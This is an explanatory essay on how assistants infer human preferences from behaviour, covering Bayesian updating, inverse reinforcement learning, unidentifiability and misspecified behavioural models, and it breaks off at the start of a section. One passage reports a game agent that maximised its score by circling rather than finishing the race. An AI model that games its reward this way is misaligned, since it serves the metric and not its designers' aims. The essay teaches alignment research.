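# Inferring what people want, and keeping assistive automation uncertain about it

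## How an assistant gets from behaviour to a guess about what someone wants

Preference inference means working out what a person wants from what they do and say. Online shops do it when they recommend products, and so do route planners and software assistants that book flights. A preference here is what a person would rather have happen, whether or not they choose it or say it. Nobody can observe a preference directly, so an assistant has to rely on evidence. In *If We Succeed*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell (2022) counts nearly anything people do as evidence, including their choices, commands and requests, the things they leave undone, and even the objects and social structures they have made.

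An assistant usually infers what someone wants in a loop. It observes some behaviour, then uses a behavioural model, which is an assumption about how a person's preferences produce their behaviour, to calculate how likely that behaviour would be under each preference the person might have. It then updates the probability it gives each preference, and these updated probabilities are its posterior. It acts on the posterior by recommending or buying something, and the next behaviour starts the loop again. Arcanjo, Li and Stein (2026), in *Agentic-Priors*, treat this kind of loop as the standard approach for systems that make recommendations or decisions for a user.

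### Instructions, intentions, preferences and values

Suppose an office worker tells an assistant to order a doughnut for four o'clock every day. An assistant that follows only the literal words of this instruction will send a doughnut to a locked building on a public holiday. The worker's intention was to have a doughnut at their desk on the days they are at work. Their preference may be for fruit, and they may have asked for doughnuts only because the café usually has no decent fruit left by four. That preference may come from a value, such as caring about their health.

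Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, treats these as different things an AI system could aim to follow, and adds others, such as a person's interests. He illustrates the danger of following instructions with the story of King Midas, who asked that everything he touched turn to gold and got exactly that. Values are harder to define. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024) proposes that they are the criteria people use in choosing, excluding those that are only a means to something else, whereas preferences depend on how a person currently understands the options. If the worker learns that the café restocks its fruit at three, the order changes but the concern for health does not.

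A preference ranks one option above another but doesn't include the reason, as Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) point out in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*. They think this matters most when something new turns up. If an assistant has learned only that a person ranks fruit above doughnuts, it has little basis for guessing whether they would want a cheese plate when the café starts selling them. It could make a somewhat better guess if it had learned that the ranking comes from a concern about health.

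The word "value" also has a technical sense, which causes a good deal of confusion, so Russell prefers to speak of preferences. In ordinary speech, a person's values help them through moral dilemmas. In economics and AI, value is a number for how desirable something is, whether that is pizza or paradise. The editor Nathan Gardels quotes Russell's phrase for this range, "from pizza to paradise", in *Human-Compatible AI*. The numbers in the example that follows are values in the technical sense.

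### A doughnut or a piece of fruit

Each afternoon a person takes either a doughnut or a piece of fruit from a tray, and an assistant keeps count. The assistant considers two hypotheses. Under H1, the person prefers doughnuts, so a doughnut is worth 1 to them and fruit is worth 0. Under H2, they prefer fruit, and the values are reversed. Each hypothesis is a reward function, a numerical score for outcomes or actions that represents a person's preferences in a model. Together they form the hypothesis space, the set of possible preferences the assistant can consider, which here doesn't include preferring no snack.

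A policy is a rule for what an agent does in each situation. "Take a doughnut every afternoon" is a policy, and so is "take a doughnut about three days in four". The assistant sees the person follow their policy one day at a time, and tries to infer the reward function that produced it using a behavioural model, which connects the two.

The simplest such model, that people always take the option they prefer, soon fails. Russell gives the example of a chess player who makes a losing move. A machine that assumed perfect rationality might well conclude that the player wanted to lose. Or suppose the person at the snack tray takes four doughnuts and then an apple. Under this model, someone who prefers doughnuts would never have taken the apple, and someone who prefers fruit would never have taken the doughnuts. Both hypotheses get probability zero, so the assistant can't tell which is more likely.

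Most work in the area therefore assumes some noise. A Boltzmann-rational person chooses better options more often, with probability proportional to exp(β × value), where β measures how reliably the person picks the better option. As Zhi-Xuan and colleagues explain, a β of zero gives completely random choice, and as β grows towards infinity the person approaches the perfect chooser. With β set to 1, the chance of a doughnut on any given afternoon is

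$$P(\text{doughnut}\mid H_1)=\frac{e^{1}}{e^{1}+e^{0}}\approx 0.73 \qquad P(\text{doughnut}\mid H_2)=\frac{e^{0}}{e^{1}+e^{0}}\approx 0.27$$

So a person who prefers doughnuts still takes fruit about one day in four.

Bayes' rule turns these chances into a posterior. In terms of odds, it says to take the odds on H1 before the observation (the prior odds) and multiply them by how much likelier the observation is under H1 than under H2:

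$$\frac{P(H_1\mid \text{doughnut})}{P(H_2\mid \text{doughnut})}=\frac{P(\text{doughnut}\mid H_1)}{P(\text{doughnut}\mid H_2)}\times\frac{P(H_1)}{P(H_2)}$$

The multiplier is 0.73 divided by 0.27, or about 2.7 (exactly e before rounding). If the assistant starts at even odds, one doughnut raises the odds of H1 to 2.7 to 1, a probability of 73%. Three doughnuts in a row raise them to about 20 to 1, or 95%, and five to about 148 to 1, or 99.3%. A piece of fruit divides the odds by the same factor, so only the difference between the two counts matters. Ten doughnuts and seven pieces of fruit leave the assistant at 95%, the same as three doughnuts alone. This calculation assumes that the preference stays fixed and that one afternoon's choice doesn't affect the next.

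How fast the assistant becomes sure depends heavily on β, a value assumed before it observes any choices. At β = 3, seeing the person choose one doughnut is enough to make it 95% sure. At β = 0, a year of doughnut choices would leave the odds even, because the assistant assumes the person chooses at random, and random choices carry no information about what someone likes.

The assistant can be nearly sure of someone's preference and still be unsure which snack they will choose next. After five doughnuts it gives H1 a probability of 99.3%, but it should expect a doughnut tomorrow with a probability of only about 73%, because under the model this person still takes fruit on roughly a quarter of afternoons.

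Suppose the person is stuck in a meeting and the assistant has to pick a snack for them. It can calculate each snack's expected value by multiplying the snack's value under each hypothesis by the probability of that hypothesis, then adding the results. After seeing the person choose one doughnut, the assistant gets an expected value of 0.73 × 1 + 0.27 × 0 = 0.73 for a doughnut and 0.27 for fruit, so it picks the doughnut. After seeing five doughnut choices, it makes the same pick, although the probability that the person prefers doughnuts has risen from 73% to 99.3%. An assistant that stored only its best guess would lose that difference.

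### Larger versions of the same calculation

Real choices rarely involve just two options with one number each. A traveller choosing between a train and a car weighs time, cost and other things. Arcanjo and colleagues describe the model that choice researchers use for this, the multinomial logit. Each option is a list of attributes, each person has a weight for every attribute, and an option's value to that person is the weighted sum of its attributes plus a random part. The probability of choosing an option has the same exponential form as in the snack tray example, but the posterior covers every possible combination of weights instead of two hypotheses.

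The random part allows a different reading of the same formula, with the same probabilities. A doughnut lover who takes an apple has made a small mistake on the Boltzmann reading, but on the logit reading they have chosen what appealed most that day, for a reason the observer could not see.

Before the first choice, an assistant has only its prior, and researchers call this the cold start problem. The prior in the snack example was even odds. If the assistant had instead started at 4 to 1 for fruit, perhaps because most people in the office eat fruit, it would give only a 40% probability that the person prefers doughnuts after the first doughnut, and 65% after the second. By the fifth it would reach 97%, close to the result with even odds.

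Arcanjo and colleagues tried to get better priors from a large language model. They gave the model a description of a traveller and asked, for instance, how many Swiss francs that person would pay to save an hour, then converted the answers into weights. Across seven sets of survey choices, this raised accuracy before any observed choice by 5 to 40 percentage points over a prior with no information. On most of the datasets, a prior built without any facts about the individual did almost as well, so most of the benefit came from general knowledge about the kind of decision. The model also underestimated its uncertainty. The researchers asked it for a plausible range around each number, but had to widen the ranges about sixteenfold to leave room for learning, and they ended up using one fixed spread for everybody.

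The same calculation can also use words, by treating an instruction as one more kind of behaviour. In *Inferring Rewards from Language in Context* (2022), an assistant books flights from a user's requests. It carries out each request and also uses it as evidence of how the user weighs things like price and carrier. The aim is for the assistant to eventually choose well from a new list of flights without an instruction.

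A language model acting as an assistant does not necessarily follow Bayes' rule when it guesses what its user wants. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) tested how language models revise their probabilities as evidence arrives in a conversation, and found that they generally violate the rule. Training can bring them closer to it. *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* (Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues, 2026) used a five-round task. In each round, an assistant recommends one of three flights and then learns which one the user wanted. The flights differ in departure time, duration, stops and price, and the user has a hidden weight for each. An ideal Bayesian assistant can compute the exact update over all the permitted weights and recommend the flight with the highest expected value.

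The researchers measured how often three versions of a small language model, Gemma-2 9B, agreed with the ideal assistant's recommendations. The untrained version agreed at close to the chance rate of one in three. A version trained on the flights users really wanted agreed 69% of the time, and one trained on the ideal assistant's own recommendations agreed 84% of the time. Some of the gap between the two trained versions arises because the score measures agreement with the assistant whose recommendations the second was trained on. But the true answers are also plausibly worse for training here, because nobody could know them from the evidence in the early rounds, whereas the evidence always supports the ideal assistant's recommendation.

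### Where the idea comes from

Economists worked on this problem first. Paul Samuelson introduced the concept of revealed preference in a 1938 article. According to Econlib's *Paul Anthony Samuelson*, he wanted to tell from a consumer's choices alone whether a change in prices had left that person better off. The approach was attractive because choices, unlike states of mind, can be observed. Later theorists proved that if a person's preferences obey certain consistency rules, a single numerical scale can represent them. Economists have since raised serious doubts about how much choices reveal.

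The idea entered computer science through machine learning. In reinforcement learning, a designer supplies a reward function and the machine learns, by trial and error, a policy that collects as much reward as possible. Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from observed behaviour. In *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) set out the problem for an agent that behaves optimally and gave three algorithms for it.

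According to AIhub's *Understanding the impact of misspecification in inverse reinforcement learning* (2023), the main change from the economists' version is that inverse reinforcement learning deals with sequences of decisions, while work on eliciting preferences typically looks at single choices. Someone who walks down two flights of stairs each afternoon gets nothing out of any one step, and the steps make sense only given the fruit stall at the bottom. For such cases, the "value" in the Boltzmann formula becomes the total reward a person can expect if they take an action now and act as well as possible afterwards.

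Ng and Russell found that a large set of reward functions can fit the same behaviour, so a person's preference may be unidentifiable, meaning that no amount of the available kind of evidence can determine it. They used rules of thumb to pick one reward function from the set. In 2007, Ramachandran and Amir instead kept the whole set and combined prior knowledge with the observed actions to give each candidate a probability, as in the snack example.

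A probability distribution of this kind is only as good as the behavioural model behind it. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports that most algorithms in the field assume the person acts optimally, is Boltzmann-rational, or follows a third, related model, which researchers sometimes justify by saying that people avoid plans a small slip would ruin. When the real person doesn't behave as assumed, the model is misspecified.

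Russell later made preference inference the centre of a proposal about how to build AI in general. In what he calls the standard model of AI, designers write down an objective and the machine pursues it. He argues that outside artificial settings such as board games, people have very little chance of writing their objectives down completely and correctly. Gabriel mentions a small, real case from a boat-racing video game, where designers trained an agent to maximise its score and it went round in circles collecting points without ever finishing the race. In his book *Human Compatible* (2019), Russell proposed three principles to replace the standard model:

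1. The machine's only objective is to realise human preferences as fully as possible.
2. The machine is initially uncertain about what those preferences are.
3. Its ultimate source of information about them is human behaviour.

The preferences he has in mind rank whole futures, including gambles between them, and not just simple tastes such as liking doughnuts. He imagines a separate model for each person, which he admits would be incomplete, rather than a single list of values for every machine. The formal version of the proposal is the assistance game, in which a person and an assistant share one reward function that only the person knows at the start.

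Bayes' rule gives the second principle an exact meaning in the snack tray example. If the assistant starts by giving H1 a probability of exactly 1, it will stay certain even if the person chooses apples for a year, because H2 starts at zero and zero multiplied by anything is zero. If it starts at 999 to 1 in favour of H1, which most people would call certain enough, seven pieces of fruit in a row bring the odds on H1 down to slightly worse than even.

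## Why the same behaviour fits opposite preferences

After the person chose five doughnuts, the assistant at the snack tray gave H1 a probability of 99.3%. It became confident so quickly because it was considering only two hypotheses, which predicted different choices. Many other reward functions fit those five choices just as well. Some differ from H1 only in their units, but under others the person doesn't want doughnuts at all.

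### Ambiguity about a perfectly rational person

Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give three reasons why an observer can't determine a person's reward function even if the person always takes the best option open to them.

One ambiguity is the choice of units. Someone for whom a doughnut is worth 1 and fruit 0 behaves like someone for whom they are worth 101 and 100, or 10 and 0. Adding the same amount to every value, or multiplying every value by the same positive number, doesn't change what the person chooses, so an observer cannot tell these versions apart. This would matter to an assistant only if it had to weigh the person's wants against somebody else's.

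Another reason is that the person might not care which snack they get. Any behaviour is optimal for someone who values every snack equally, so an indifferent person could take five hundred doughnuts in a row. Amin and Singh show that no series of experiments can exclude this, and they set the case aside because observers usually believe that the behaviour they study has some purpose. Under the Boltzmann model from the snack example, repeatedly choosing doughnuts is evidence against indifference, but only because the model assumes that indifferent people pick at random. On that assumption, an indifferent person would take five doughnuts in a row about 3% of the time, and a doughnut lover about 21% of the time.

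The remaining reason is that different preferences can lead to the same best policy. In Amin and Singh's example, an agent in a maze always takes a shortest path to a spot called x. Perhaps only x is rewarding, or perhaps another spot, y, is slightly rewarding too, and the agent passes through it whenever a shortest path allows. An observer who can move the walls can remove this ambiguity by watching the agent in new layouts. In one, the agent's route shows that y is rewarding. In another, the agent goes to y when x is at least 11 steps away and y at most 4, which shows roughly how the two rewards compare.

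If the observer can design any environment, a small number of experiments will recover the whole reward function, apart from its units. The observer first finds the person's best and worst outcomes through direct choices, then asks them to choose between each remaining outcome for certain and a gamble between the best and the worst. Suppose a doughnut is best, no snack is worst, and fruit is in between. If the person prefers fruit to a 50% chance of a doughnut, the value of fruit to them is more than halfway from no snack to a doughnut, and the next gamble offers a 75% chance. Each answer halves the remaining range, so ten answers fix the value of fruit to within a thousandth of the gap between best and worst.

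Amin and Singh admit that nobody has this much control over another agent's surroundings. They also simulated a weaker observer, who could only build walls in a 10-by-10 maze. One spot in the maze was worth 10, five were worth 1 and the rest were worth nothing. With a single maze, even the best method they tried had an error of more than 5. Working alongside the person doesn't by itself remove the ambiguity. *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) notes that it remained in an early version of the assistance game, which had only one task.

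Whether the remaining ambiguity is harmful depends on where the assistant uses what it has learned. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* shows that it is harmless if the environment stays the same and the person behaves as the assistant assumes. With enough data on a Boltzmann-rational person, who sometimes slips, an assistant can rank every policy correctly. A person who never slips reveals less, usually only which policies are best, because the frequency of slips shows how strong a preference is. For example, an assistant can infer how much more someone likes doughnuts than fruit if they take fruit on 27% of afternoons, but only that they prefer doughnuts if they never take fruit.

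The guarantee no longer holds if the environment changes even slightly. For example, a machine might give out an apple or a banana with equal probability, and a person's behaviour might show that a turn on it is worth 0.5 to them on average. An apple could be worth 1 and a banana 0, or an apple 1,000 and a banana −999, since both average 0.5. If the machine now gives apples 49% of the time, a turn is worth 0.49 on the first set of values and −19.49 on the second. A sensible prior would give the second set a very low probability, which helps in practice, but that confidence comes from the prior and not from the person's behaviour.

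A change in how much the person cares about delay causes a similar problem. Let γ be the discount factor, the share of its value that a reward keeps for each step of waiting, and attach any number Φ to each situation. Then take the original reward R for doing a in situation s and ending up in s′, and replace it with

$$R'(s,a,s')=R(s,a,s')+\gamma\,\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$$

Each step now adds a credit for the situation the person enters and subtracts the credit for the one they leave. Over a long run, all the credits cancel except the one for the starting point, which the person can't change, so they make the same decisions under R and R′. According to *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026), this ambiguity remains however rich the data are. But the credits cancel only for one value of γ, so using R′ to choose actions can lead to the wrong ones if γ changes.

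Economists found the same limit in the 1990s. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which compares the two fields, adds that some predictions about new circumstances hold even when the reward function is partly unknown.

### A planner and a reward function

So far we have assumed that the person chooses well, apart from random slips. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop that assumption. They describe a person as a reward function R and a planner p, which turns the reward function into a policy. The planner contains all of the person's reasoning skill, biases, forgetfulness and weakness of will. A behavioural model is an assistant's guess about the planner.

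The assistant can observe only the policy π = p(R), which the planner p and the reward R produce together. To make its task as easy as possible, Armstrong and Mindermann give it the whole policy, meaning what the person would do in every situation. It can then predict the person's behaviour perfectly, so further observation would add no information.

Even knowing a person's entire policy doesn't rule out any reward function, because for any policy and any reward function, some planner maps the reward function to the policy. One such planner ignores the reward function and always produces the observed policy.

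Armstrong and Mindermann then construct three absurd explanations, which they call degenerate pairs. Suppose a person's policy is to take a doughnut from the tray and ride the lift to the second floor. All three pairs in this table predict that policy perfectly.

| Planner | Reward function | What it implies about the person |
|---|---|---|
| Indifferent: produces the observed policy whatever the reward | 0 for everything | They want nothing, and take the doughnut and the lift anyway |
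| Greedy: takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever they do, 0 for anything else | They want everything they do, accidents included |
| Anti-greedy: takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever they do, 0 for anything else | They hate doughnuts and lifts, and always pick the worst option |

An assistant that accepted the indifferent pair would have no reason to do anything for this person. One that accepted the greedy pair would help them repeat their habits, including the bad ones, and one that accepted the anti-greedy pair would try to keep them away from everything they choose.

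An assistant that can't exclude any reward function could do badly. Armstrong and Mindermann measure how badly by regret, which is how much reward the person misses because the assistant didn't do the best thing for them. They use a theorem that Tom Everitt and colleagues proved for a related problem to show that, whatever the assistant does, there is some reward function for which the regret is at least half of the largest regret possible.

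The snack tray shows why. Suppose the assistant fetches a doughnut with probability q and fruit otherwise. If the person wants doughnuts, the expected regret is 1 − q, and if they want fruit it is q. These add up to 1, so at least one is a half or more, and the assistant minimises its worst-case regret by choosing each snack with equal probability. The same reasoning works in general, because the opposite of every reward function is also a candidate. This worst-case analysis treats no reward function as more likely than any other, so an assistant with a good prior could expect to do much better.

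### A fruit lover who takes doughnuts

The degenerate pairs are easy to laugh off, but an ordinary explanation causes the same trouble. Let H3 be the hypothesis that the person wants fruit, as in H2, but gives in to temptation at the tray, so that they choose exactly as H1 predicts. They take a doughnut with probability 0.73 and fruit with probability 0.27. Bayes' rule then gives

$$\frac{P(H_1\mid \text{doughnut})}{P(H_3\mid \text{doughnut})}=\frac{0.73}{0.73}\times\frac{P(H_1)}{P(H_3)}$$

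The multiplier is 1, and it is also 1 for a piece of fruit, so the odds between H1 and H3 never change, however long the assistant watches.

If all three hypotheses start at one third, then after five doughnuts H2 is down to 0.3%, while H1 and H3 have 49.8% each. The assistant can almost rule out a fruit lover who usually manages to take fruit, but not one who usually gives in. If it now has to fetch a snack, the expected value is 0.498 for a doughnut and 0.502 for fruit, so it brings fruit.

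Suppose instead that the assistant's prior makes H1 four times as likely as H3. The odds stay at 4 to 1, so the probability of H1 can approach 80% but never pass it. That limit comes entirely from the prior. The original assistant reached 99.3% only because its hypothesis space left out H3, which is equivalent to giving H3 a prior of zero.

Amin and Singh's remedy was to change the surroundings. Suppose the person orders the afternoon's snack in the morning, with no tray in sight, and orders fruit. This fits H3, but it also fits a doughnut lover who orders whatever sounds respectable and is glad to find doughnuts on the tray later. Because a planner can work differently in every situation, some planner will always reconcile a love of doughnuts with the new behaviour. To count the morning order as evidence for H3, the assistant has to assume that people choose more wisely in the morning than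 in front of a tray. That is plausible, but the assistant can't learn it from the choices alone.

In physics, it is harmless for two theories to make the same predictions. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a post by Armstrong, describes a theory in which invisible angels push particles around exactly as general relativity predicts. No experiment could distinguish the two theories, and there is no need to distinguish them. H1 and H3 also make the same predictions, but an assistant that believed H1 would order more doughnuts, while one that believed H3 might hide them.

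A reader's comment on the same post gives two more uncomfortable cases. A man who drinks coffee every morning may want to drink less, so that each cup is a mistake. Someone who has never tried heroin might also be making a mistake, because if they tried it they would behave as if they wanted more. Most people would accept the first explanation and reject the second, though both treat the person's behaviour as an error.

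### Predicting people and helping them

The AI researcher Paul Christiano had reached a similar conclusion without theorems in *The easy goal inference problem is still hard* (2015). He imagines an assistant with unlimited computing power and a complete table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations. The assistant only has to produce a reasonable approximation of what the person wants. He calls this the easy version because it removes every practical obstacle, but he thought its general case was still wide open.

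The table would be enough if the assistant only had to match the person. To do better, it has to know which parts of their behaviour are mistakes. Christiano therefore calls the model of a person's errors "the main affair". The usual methods of machine learning can't supply this model, because they reward accurate prediction, and an assistant can get better at predicting when someone will choose doughnuts without learning whether that choice is a mistake.

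He doesn't expect studying the brain to give a neat answer either. People are not rational agents who make random errors. He thinks that if there is a principled answer to what the brain is optimising, it is most likely something like reproductive success, which nobody wants an assistant to pursue for them.

Christiano thinks the approach works in narrow domains such as driving, where people act almost rationally and a simple model of their errors is about right. He doubts that it would work for designing a city or running a company. He says the problem is unsolved and needs new ideas, not that it is impossible to solve.

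Researchers keep looking for better behavioural models. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026), for instance, drops the common assumption that a person's policy stays fixed and models someone who is still learning. It assumes less than some earlier work on people who learn, but it still needs an assumption about how preferences lead to actions.

### Choosing the simplest explanation

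When several theories fit the same data, scientists usually prefer the simplest, a habit known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this doesn't get rid of the degenerate pairs. They use a standard measure of simplicity, Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length of the shortest computer program that produces something.

Their argument starts from the fact that applying a planner to a reward function gives the policy. A program for any pair therefore needs little added code to become a program for the policy, so it can't be much shorter than the policy's shortest program. A few extra lines of code also turn the policy into any of the degenerate pairs. The greedy planner, for example, is a loop that finds the largest number, and its reward function checks whether an action is the one the person would take. So the degenerate pairs are about as short as a pair can be. Counting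 running time as well as length doesn't rule out the indifferent pair, which takes hardly longer to run than the policy itself.

You can also turn a pair into its opposite by putting a minus sign in front of both the planner and the reward function. H3 is H1 with both signs flipped, once the units are adjusted. The two pairs always have about the same complexity, because the minus signs add very little.

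The final step is the conjecture that any sensible account of a person is much longer than the degenerate pairs. Armstrong and Mindermann support it with the example of anchoring bias. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. A sensible account of these people would have to include how large the bias is in each case, as well as hundreds of other biases.

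Critics have found a gap in this argument. The sensible pair may be very long, but so is the policy. Perhaps the shortest program for someone's behaviour stores what they want and how they plan, and calculates their actions from that. Each degenerate pair is built from the policy, so its shortest program would then contain the sensible pair plus a few more lines, and a search for the shortest pair would find the sensible one first. The critics add that physics also has degenerate explanations, such as a "law" that lists every event, yet few people conclude that simplicity is useless in physics.

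The best answer is that a sensible pair contains judgements that the policy doesn't, such as that paying more because of a social security number is a bias but paying more for better chocolate isn't. Unless some short program can extract all such judgements from behaviour, the sensible pair must be longer than the policy. Nobody has found such a program, which is some evidence for the conjecture but doesn't settle it.

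Critics also point out that two hypotheses of "about the same" complexity may still differ enough to matter. In a typical simplicity prior, each extra bit of program length halves a hypothesis's probability, so if the two minus signs add ten bits, H1 would start about a thousand times more likely than H3. But program length depends on the programming language. Armstrong and Mindermann concede that their result is false in a language where the single symbol 0 stands for the sensible pair. They restrict it to "reasonable" languages, where operations like flipping a sign are short, but there is no agreed definition of a reasonable language. Someone could design a language in which human wants and weaknesses take only a few symbols, but the answer would then depend on the theory of human psychology built into the language.

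Even a clear winner wouldn't solve the assistant's problem. If H1 wins over H3 because it is shorter, it wins for everyone who takes doughnuts, including people who want fruit.

### Normative assumptions

People seem to infer each other's preferences from behaviour every day. Someone who watches a colleague eat a doughnut, sigh and push the plate away has a fair idea of what the colleague wants, and other people in the room would probably agree. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this, but their theorems apply to human observers as well as machines. They conclude that people must share some assumptions that go beyond simplicity and don't come from observation.

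Armstrong's two posts titled *Normative assumptions* (2017) define normative assumptions as those that can distinguish between planner-reward pairs that produce the same policy. To show how widely people share them, he notes that almost everyone agrees that anchoring is a bias, and almost nobody defends it as something people value.

The Boltzmann model also contains a normative assumption, that what a person chooses most often is what they want. This rules out H3 before any choice is observed. Giving more weight to choices made in advance is also a normative assumption, and it favours H3 if the person orders fruit in the morning.

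Armstrong's first example of such an assumption is that stated regret is accurate. Suppose the assistant assumes that people who give in to temptation say they regret it after 60% of their doughnuts, and that doughnut lovers say so after 10%. The assistant starts with odds of 4 to 1 in favour of H1. A single "I wish I'd had the apple" multiplies the odds of H3 against H1 by six, so H3 is now favoured 3 to 2. Without the assumption, the remark is one more piece of behaviour to explain, and the person may love doughnuts and also enjoy complaining about them.

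Another kind of assumption concerns how a person reaches a decision. Armstrong and Mindermann describe Alice, who is playing poker against Bob with a very strong hand and chooses to call rather than fold. She may want to win his money, or she may want to flatter him by letting him win, and in this hand the two reward functions are exact opposites. If she concluded from her cards that she would probably win, she wants the money. If she ignored her cards, judged from Bob's confident manner that she would probably lose, and called anyway, she wants to flatter him. Her action is the same either way, so an observer would need to see her reasoning and know which parts of it represent the cards and which represent Bob. This is hard with a computer program and much harder with a brain.

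Armstrong compares this with the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea that people treat something as having beliefs and desires because this helps them predict what it will do. In *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance*, Armstrong argues that an assistant instead needs to read preferences in order to satisfy them. Better predictions can't show whether the assistant has chosen the right normative assumptions.

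People also agree on these assumptions only up to a point. Armstrong admits that different people and cultures would resolve conflicts between the assumptions very differently. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a study in which Americans and Indians gave systematically different explanations of the same behaviour. In another study, people disagreed about which choices in a set of gambles were rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument for the other side. If an assistant asked one of these people which of their choices had been mistakes, the answer could depend on whether they had heard that argument yet.

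## What happens when the model of the person is wrong

An assistant can't learn from behaviour alone how someone's preferences lead to their choices, so it has to make an assumption about this. If the assumption is false, more evidence may not correct it, and the assistant can end up almost certain of a preference the person doesn't have.

### Twenty days at the snack tray

Suppose the person at the snack tray wants fruit on reflection but takes a doughnut on 16 days out of 20. The assistant again considers only H1 (they prefer doughnuts) and H2 (they prefer fruit), starting at even odds with β = 1. Each doughnut still multiplies the odds on H1 by e, and each piece of fruit divides them by e. After 20 days,

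$$\frac{P(H_1\mid\text{20 days})}{P(H_2\mid\text{20 days})}=\frac{e^{16}}{e^{4}}=e^{12}\approx 163{,}000$$

The assistant now gives a false hypothesis a probability of 99.9994%. Starting out more sceptical would only have delayed this. An assistant that started with odds of 1,000 to 1 in favour of fruit would still favour doughnuts by 163 to 1 on day 20. If the person carries on in the same way for another 20 days, an assistant that started at even odds will favour doughnuts by 26 billion to 1.

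Bayes' rule only compares the hypotheses in the hypothesis space. As evidence builds up, almost all the probability goes to whichever one predicts the behaviour best, even if none is true. H1 predicts a doughnut on 73% of days and H2 on 27%. The person takes one on 80%, which is much closer to H1's prediction. The true explanation, that they want fruit and usually give in to temptation, isn't in the space.

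Sixteen doughnuts in 20 days isn't unusual either, since the assistant would expect 14 or 15 if H1 were true.

Better predictions make things worse here. If the assistant adjusts β to fit the record, the best value is about 1.39, at which H1 predicts doughnuts on 80% of days. Each doughnut then multiplies the odds by 4, and the final odds are 4¹², or about 17 million to 1. *Model Mis-specification and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Steinhardt and Evans, 2017) starts from much the same point as Christiano, that accurate predictions of behaviour don't guarantee correct conclusions about its causes.

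Without help, the person gets fruit on 4 days out of 20. If the assistant fetches the snack it infers they want, they get a doughnut every day. An assistant that ignored the evidence and tossed a coin would bring fruit on about 10 days.

*Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) found the same thing in simulations of people with various biases. An assistant that treated a biased person as Boltzmann-rational could do worse than one that kept its prior and learned nothing. The paper scored an assistant by its log loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability it gives to the person's true preference, so lower is better. At the snack tray, an assistant that never updates has a log loss of 0.69, compared with 12 for one that updates for 20 days.

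### Ways to misread a person

An assistant may allow for mistakes but expect the wrong kind. In an example from Chan and colleagues, a simulated person on a small icy grid walks to a reward near the bottom and ignores another at the top. A Boltzmann-rational person would probably do this only if the bottom reward were worth nearly as much as the top one. But this person plans at most four steps ahead, and the top reward is further away. An assistant that assumes Boltzmann rationality concludes that the person cares little about the difference between the rewards, when the person never compared them. Someone who takes a doughnut because they didn't think of the fruit stall downstairs would mislead the assistant in the same way.

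People also act on false beliefs. In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (2022), Hong, Bhatia and Dragan had ten people play Lunar Lander, a video game about steering a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before moving far enough sideways. An observer who didn't know where the pad was and assumed the players understood the physics would guess that the pad was closer to the crash sites than it really was.

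An assistant that assumes the wrong discount rate will misjudge how much a person values later benefits. Suppose a doughnut is worth 1 immediately, and fruit's only value is a health benefit that arrives 30 days later. The person takes each snack half the time, so under the Boltzmann model they value the two equally when they choose. If they discount the future by 5% a day, the benefit must be worth about 4.7 when it arrives, because 4.7 × 0.95³⁰ is about 1. An assistant that assumes 1% a day would calculate about 1.35. If the same benefit could arrive tomorrow, the assistant would refuse to give up two doughnuts for it on the person's behalf, even though the person would give up four.

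Designers can't simply look up the rate at which people discount the future, because published estimates vary quite widely, as Skalse and Abate (2024) note in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*. A short record makes the rate harder to estimate, because a few weeks of behaviour may show only what a person gives up for a long plan before it brings any benefit.

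Sometimes the assistant is wrong about what the person could have chosen. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2020), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, describe a shopper who notices only an expensive packet of peanuts with flashy packaging and buys it, missing a cheaper packet with more peanuts on the same shelf. A robot that assumes the shopper compared the two infers that the shopper likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

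The same error at the snack tray can make the assistant almost certain without any evidence. If the fruit has always run out by the time the person arrives, but the assistant treats it as still available, seeing the person take 20 doughnuts raises its odds on H1 to e²⁰, or about 485 million to 1. The odds shouldn't change, because taking the only snack available reveals nothing about what the person prefers.

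Freedman and colleagues tested these errors on four simulated grids containing lava. A simulated person demonstrated the best route available to them. A robot then inferred their preferences from that route, once with the correct list of available routes and once with a wrong list. The table shows the average regret from using the wrong list, over 24 random cases of each kind. A negative number means the wrong list happened to help.

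| Robot's list of the person's options | Person could choose the best option | Person could not choose the best option |
|---|---|---|
| Too short | 0.04 | Not possible |
| Too long | −0.04 | 0.23 |
| Includes false options and omits real ones | −0.001 | 2.06 |

The median regret was zero for every kind of error, so the robot often chose an equally good route despite the error. The average was 2.06 because of a few disasters, the worst of which had a regret of 24.7. Disasters happened when the person's choice was the worst route on the robot's list. In one example, the person had only bad routes available and took the least bad. The robot's list contained shorter routes with less lava, so the robot concluded that the person wanted a long walk through lava, when they wanted the opposite.

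When the person could choose the best option, a list that was too short tended to make the robot overconfident, and one that was too long made it underconfident. Freedman and colleagues suggest that designers prefer a long list because it makes the disasters less likely. But a long list doesn't always help. In the peanut example, the robot's list is already too long, and it still gets the shopper's preferences backwards because the shopper noticed only the worse packet.

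### How much damage a small error does

Nobody will ever have a perfect model of a person, so it matters a lot whether we can infer nearly correct preferences from a nearly correct model. Hong and colleagues prove one discouraging and one encouraging result about this.

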